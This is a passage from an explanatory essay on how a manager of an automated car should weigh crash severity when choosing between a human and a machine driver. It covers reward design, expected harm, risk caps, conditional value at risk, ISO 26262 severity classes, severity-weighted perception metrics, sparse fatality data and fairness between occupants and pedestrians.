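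Such a small penalty for crashing encourages risky driving. Suppose a cautious driver always arrives after 167 steps and scores −67, while a bolder one arrives after 150 steps and scores −50, but sometimes crashes and scores −184. The bolder driver has the better average as long as the chance of a crash is below 17/134, or about 13 percent. A manager that had learned these scores perfectly would choose the bolder driver even if it crashed on one trip in eight, to save 1.7 seconds on each of the others.

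The score also doesn't reflect how bad the crash is. Fuchs and colleagues could fix this by deducting more for a worse crash. The manager would still receive one score at the end of each trip, so they wouldn't need to rate every choice it makes.

Fuchs and colleagues' later reward, from 2024, ranks every successful trip above every failed one, but it doesn't prevent bad gambles either. If the scaling factor *ν* is 0.1, a driver who always reaches the goal but triggers ten interventions averages 0.24. A driver who triggers two interventions but fails half the time averages 0.30, so the manager would choose the second driver. They used tanh to keep penalties within bounds during training. Putting severity inside the same function would not help much, because tanh flattens large numbers. Harms of 30 units and 300 units would both score close to −1.

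Work on delegation outside driving often has the same gap. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) derives the best rule for handing decisions to a person when all errors are equally serious. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026), a framework for teams of AI agents, measures safety as the share of decisions that fall outside set limits, so a slight breach counts as much as a severe one. Yan and colleagues let the frequency of an AI agent's errors vary but keep the distribution of their severity fixed, so the manager in their model can respond to a run of errors but not to a change in how serious they are.

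### Adding up probability and cost

The usual remedy is to choose the driver with the lowest expected harm. For each possible driver *d*, the manager calculates:

*H*(*d*) = *p*₁*C*₁ + *p*₂*C*₂ + … + *K*

*p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities of each kind of failure with that driver in control, and *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are the costs assigned to those failures. *K* is the cost of switching, which is zero for the driver already in control.

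Suppose that in a million encounters with hazards, a person would have 100 crashes that each cause one minor injury and 1 crash that kills someone. The machine would have 40 minor crashes and 3 fatal ones, which is fewer than half as many crashes but three times as many deaths. If a death counts as much as *w* minor crashes, the person's weighted total is 100 + *w* and the machine's is 40 + 3*w*.

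| A death counts for | Person's total | Machine's total | Better driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minor crash | 101 | 43 | Machine |
| 10 minor crashes | 110 | 70 | Machine |
| 30 minor crashes | 130 | 130 | Equal |
| 100 minor crashes | 200 | 340 | Person |
| 333 minor crashes | 433 | 1,039 | Person |

The person is the better choice once a death counts for more than 30 minor crashes, and few people would defend a lower weight. The US Department of Transportation has long valued a minor injury at 0.3 percent of a death when judging safety measures, which gives the 333 in the table. Designers can calculate the weight at which the better choice changes. If all reasonable weights fall on the same side of it, they don't have to agree on an exact one.

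The risk of the handover itself can change whether the person or the machine should drive. If the machine is driving and each handover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a minor crash, handing over adds 100 minor crashes per million encounters. The person is then the better choice only if a death counts for more than 80 minor crashes. If handovers also caused two deaths per million, the machine would be the better choice however heavily deaths were weighted. Takeovers at speed can kill people, so counting each handover as a fixed inconvenience is not enough.

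*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rule of the same form for AI agents, which should pass a decision to an expert when their own expected loss exceeds the expert's plus the loss that asking itself causes. It adds that handing over is most valuable before the agent commits itself, because side effects may build up afterwards. In a car, the commitment comes mainly from speed. At 100 km/h, a handover 200 metres from a stopped lorry may save everyone, but one at 40 metres probably won't.

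Weighing failures by expected harm also means that a machine needs more confidence to act alone when a mistake would be worse, as with the threshold for emergency braking. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI agents, in which the required confidence never falls as severity rises.

### Caps, worst cases and strict rankings

A common objection to minimizing expected harm is that it lets enough small benefits outweigh a death. If a death counts 333 times as much as a minor injury, preventing 334 minor injuries would justify one extra death. Three other rules limit such trades.

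Under a **cap on the probability of death**, the manager excludes any driver above a set limit and chooses the best of those who remain. With a cap of 2 deaths per million encounters, only the person qualifies. With a cap of 5, both do, and the manager picks the machine if it then chooses the driver with fewer crashes. A cap is easy to state and check, but a cap of 2 allows 1.9 deaths per million and forbids 2.1. If the cap were 0.5, neither driver would qualify, so the policy would also need a fallback, such as slowing down or refusing to start the trip.

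**Conditional value at risk**, a measure borrowed from finance, is the average harm of the worst outcomes. Suppose the manager looks at the worst 10 outcomes in a million and counts a death as 20 minor crashes. The person's worst 10 are 1 death and 9 minor crashes, which average 2.9. The machine's are 3 deaths and 7 minor crashes, which average 6.7. The person is the better choice by this measure, although the machine has the lower expected harm with the same weight, 100 compared with 120.

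The result depends heavily on how many of the worst outcomes the manager counts. If it counts only the single worst outcome in a million, the drivers tie because each one's is a death. If it counts the worst 101 or more, it includes every crash, and the rule gives the same answer as expected harm. A designer who picks the share of outcomes is also implicitly deciding how much weight to give deaths.

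A **strict ranking** compares deaths first, minor injuries only if the deaths are equal, and time only if the injuries are equal too. It picks the person, and would do so even if the person had 100,000 minor crashes. Every trip carries some risk of death, and driving more slowly nearly always reduces it. Since the rule lets no saving of time offset a death, a car that followed it exactly would crawl or stay parked.

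Designers could treat small differences in risk as ties, but then the choices can go round in circles. Consider three possible drivers, one of them a remote operator, and a rule that ignores differences of less than 0.5 deaths per million:

| Driver | Deaths per million | Minor crashes per million |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.0 | 300 |
| Machine | 1.4 | 200 |
| Remote operator | 1.8 | 100 |

The machine ranks above the person because their death rates are treated as equal and the machine has fewer minor crashes. The remote operator ranks above the machine for the same reason. But the person ranks above the remote operator, because a difference of 0.8 deaths per million is too large to ignore. A manager that compared two drivers at a time could therefore keep switching among the three forever.

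None of these rules is clearly best. Minimizing expected harm, with a high weight on deaths, gives consistent choices and can account for the drawbacks of switching control. A cap adds a limit that a regulator can enforce. A strict ranking is useful mainly as a warning about the time penalty. If a policy needs a time penalty, it should be so small that no realistic delay could justify a noticeable rise in the risk of death.

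### Severity classes in the car industry's safety standard

Carmakers already rate hazards by severity, exposure and controllability under ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems. Severity is how badly the hazard could hurt someone. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters. Controllability is how easily the driver or others nearby could avoid the harm.

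NHTSA applied the standard to systems that keep a car centred in its lane, and set out one method for assigning the severity classes:

| Class | Injuries | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | None | At most a 10% chance of any injury |
| S1 | Light or moderate | More than a 10% chance of any injury |
| S2 | Severe, survival probable | More than a 10% chance of a serious injury or worse |
| S3 | Life-threatening or fatal | More than a 10% chance of a critical injury or worse |

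The three ratings together determine how rigorously engineers must design the system, from ordinary quality management up through levels A, B, C and D. The standard lists the results in a table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10, the highest possible, gives D. A total of 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less needs only ordinary quality management. Unexpected steering into oncoming traffic on an ordinary main road might rate severity 3, exposure 4 and controllability 3, which total 10 and give D.

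Because the numbers add, raising severity by one step has the same effect as raising exposure by one step. The top exposure class covers situations that take up more than 10 percent of driving time, and the next covers roughly 1 to 10 percent. Under the standard, a step of severity is therefore roughly equivalent to a tenfold change in frequency, and S3 counts for about 100 times as much as S1. This is only an inference from the table, but a weight of 100 would favour the person in the example.

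ISO 26262's severity classes are too coarse to serve as a delegation policy. A crash with an 11 percent chance of a critical injury and one with a 90 percent chance are both S3. Engineers also assign the ratings during design, to decide how carefully to build a part, and not from moment to moment on the road. The standard deals with malfunctions, so a camera that works as designed but can't see through fog falls under a companion standard, ISO 21448.

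The controllability scale is more useful because it takes the other party into account. NHTSA examined five hazards of lane centring under partial automation and rated four of them B with an attentive driver and D with an inattentive one. The fifth, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, was rated D in both cases. For Levels 4 and 5, NHTSA found no clear guidance in the standard and assumed the worst controllability class, since such a car may have no steering wheel. A delegation policy could likewise count a failure as worse when nobody else can correct it.

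The part of the standard that defines these classes dates from December 2018. Work on its replacement began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Publication is planned for the second quarter of 2028, according to the consultancy Omnex (2026). In the meantime, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025) offers guidance on demonstrating the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

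### Detection scores that include severity

Researchers at the University of Tübingen have built severity into the scoring of perception software. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give each missed object a weight:

weight = criticality × severity

Criticality measures, from 0 to 1, how urgently the car needs to detect an object. For a vehicle on a collision course, criticality is about 0.99 at one second before collision, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. A pedestrian within about 5 or 6 metres always scores 1, because people on foot can change direction suddenly.

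Severity also runs from 0 to 1 and comes from injury risk curves, with separate ones for pedestrians and for people in vehicles. The pedestrian curves use the car's speed *V* in km/h and the pedestrian's age *A*. The probability of death is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), where:

*x* = −8.0941 + 0.0012*V*² + 0.0525*A*

For a 40-year-old hit at 50 km/h, that comes to about 5 percent. A similar formula gives an 80 percent chance of death or serious injury, which the metric converts to a severity of 0.64.

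The final step combines the weights into an object safety score, in which the worst miss has a weight of 16 and the next worst a weight of 4. In one simulated scene, the software failed to detect a car approaching from the left on a collision course. The object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two cars converged, while the F1 score, a standard measure that combines misses and false detections, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Over 159 simulated accidents, F1 averaged 0.97 and the object safety score 0.70. Gamerdinger and colleagues used a statistical model of a sensor instead of real detection software. They also note that the two scores agree in most scenes.

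The severity weights differ far too little for a delegation policy. A certain death has a severity of 1.0, only 2.5 times the 0.4 given to an even chance of a serious injury. Correct detections can also still offset a dangerous miss in the score. If the car misses that 40-year-old pedestrian and nothing else nearby is critical, the object score is 0.36, which the paper's scale labels "very bad". If the car also detects nine other equally critical objects, the score rises to 0.63, or "good", though the pedestrian is in just as much danger.

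An older metric from the same group avoids this problem because a single miss can reduce the whole score to 0. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a conference in 2020) describes the metric, which multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the worst miss. The factor is 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 if someone would probably die. In one street scene, the software found five of nine objects and reported no phantom objects, but it scored 0 because it missed a cyclist in the car's path.

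That works much like a strict ranking and has a similar weakness, because software that misses one cyclist scores 0, the same as software that misses ten. The factors for injuries are also a matter of convenience, since Volk and colleagues set them by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into even steps.

Severity can change which detector looks better. Volk and colleagues compared two detectors on recordings of real streets. Faster R-CNN had a higher average precision than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48). The difference in safety score is small, but a designer who looked only at average precision would have thought Faster R-CNN was clearly better.

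### Deaths are too rare to learn from

All of these rules need an estimate of how often each driver would kill someone, and experience provides it very slowly. If deaths occur at random at a rate of *λ* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is *e*^(−*λn*). Setting that to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

*λ* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

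The death rate on US roads is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles by June 2026, after years of operation. Any change to the software weakens the evidence, because the earlier miles were driven by a different version.

The same formula applies to perfect test results. The trained manager in the 2023 simulations had no avoidable collisions. If it made about 50 test trips in each case, as the random manager seems to have done, its true rate of avoidable collisions could still be as high as 6 percent of trips.

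A manager that learns by trial and error has an even harder task. The machine in the example kills someone in 3 of every million encounters, so there is an 86 percent chance that 50,000 practice encounters include no deaths. The manager would then learn that the machine is harmless, and raising the penalty for a death would make no difference because the manager would never receive it. If one death did occur, the observed rate would be 20 per million, nearly seven times too high.

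The figures of 1 and 3 deaths would also be uncertain if they came from only one million encounters with each driver. If the two drivers were equally dangerous, the machine would still account for at least three of four deaths 31 percent of the time by chance. Researchers would need to observe about 30 deaths to have a good chance of confirming a threefold difference.

Engineers have several ways around this, all of which rest on assumptions:

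- They can make dangerous situations more common in simulation and then correct for it. If fog with a stopped car ahead occurs a thousand times as often as on real roads, they divide the resulting deaths by a thousand. The answer is only as good as the simulated fog, sensors and people.
- They can count milder crashes and use injury risk curves to estimate the deaths. Ten pedestrians hit at 50 km/h, each with an 8 percent risk of dying, count as 0.8 deaths even if all ten survive.
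- They can use the upper limit of the estimate instead of the estimate itself. After 100,000 encounters without a death, a cautious manager would assume that the machine might kill 30 people per million.

Milder crashes are the most practical source of data, but the data must include impact speeds. A manager that only counted minor crashes would choose the machine in the example, which has fewer of them but kills more people. Judging a driver by the upper limit of its estimated death rate is safer but penalises anything new. Under a cap of 2 deaths per million encounters, a machine would have to complete 1.5 million encounters without a death before the manager let it drive, so it would have to gain that experience in simulation or under close supervision.

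### Who bears the harm

So far, a death has counted the same whoever dies. But people inside a car have seat belts and airbags and chose to make the trip, while a pedestrian has no protection and gains nothing from it. The choice of driver can move risk from one group to the other. In this invented case, the machine is better at detecting stopped lorries and the person is better at noticing pedestrians:

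| Driver | Occupants killed per 10 million encounters | Pedestrians killed per 10 million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 | 10 |
| Machine | 5 | 30 |

If every death counts equally, the person is the better choice, with 30 deaths to the machine's 35. If an occupant's death counts double, the machine is the better choice, with a weighted total of 40 to the person's 50. More crash data could make the figures in the table more accurate, but it couldn't settle which weights are right.

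On the impartial view, every life counts the same and the policy should minimise total harm. This rule is simple and probably what most people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be in the car or on the pavement. Critics reply that it permits a company to put strangers at risk for its customers' benefit whenever doing so slightly reduces the total.

Others would give occupants priority, arguing that a carmaker has a duty to the people who buy and ride in its cars, and that an impartial car saves no one if nobody will buy it. In surveys published in 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people, but preferred not to ride in one. This preference is a weak reason to think that occupants' lives matter more, but it is a reason for regulators to set the weights,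 since carmakers that compete for buyers will be tempted to favour occupants.

The opposite view gives priority to people outside the car, because they neither chose the risk nor benefit from it. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving partly supported this view in 2017, when it wrote that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. It also rejected any distinction by age, sex or other personal features in an unavoidable accident, but accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable.

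The ban on personal features conflicts with the most accurate estimates of harm. On the pedestrian curve that Gamerdinger and colleagues use, a 30-year-old hit at 50 km/h has a 3 percent risk of dying and an 80-year-old has a 29 percent risk. A policy that minimised expected deaths would protect the older person more, though one that counted years of life lost might do the reverse. Gamerdinger and colleagues' metric uses age only to score software after the event, which is much less troubling than a car that guesses people's ages as it drives. Protective equipment raises the same problem. The philosopher Patrick Lin has pointed out that a car that minimises injury might steer towards a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, which would punish people for being careful.

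A delegation manager will rarely face such a stark choice, because it decides who drives, not whom to hit. Its decisions spread small risks over many trips, so fairness between groups is a more practical concern than dilemmas about individuals. An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 described a strict standard under which no category of road user should face more risk from automated cars than from conventional driving. This standard would exclude the machine in the table, which triples pedestrian deaths. It would also exclude a machine that cut occupant deaths from 20 to 0 but raised pedestrian deaths from 10 to 11, even though that machine would save 19 lives overall.
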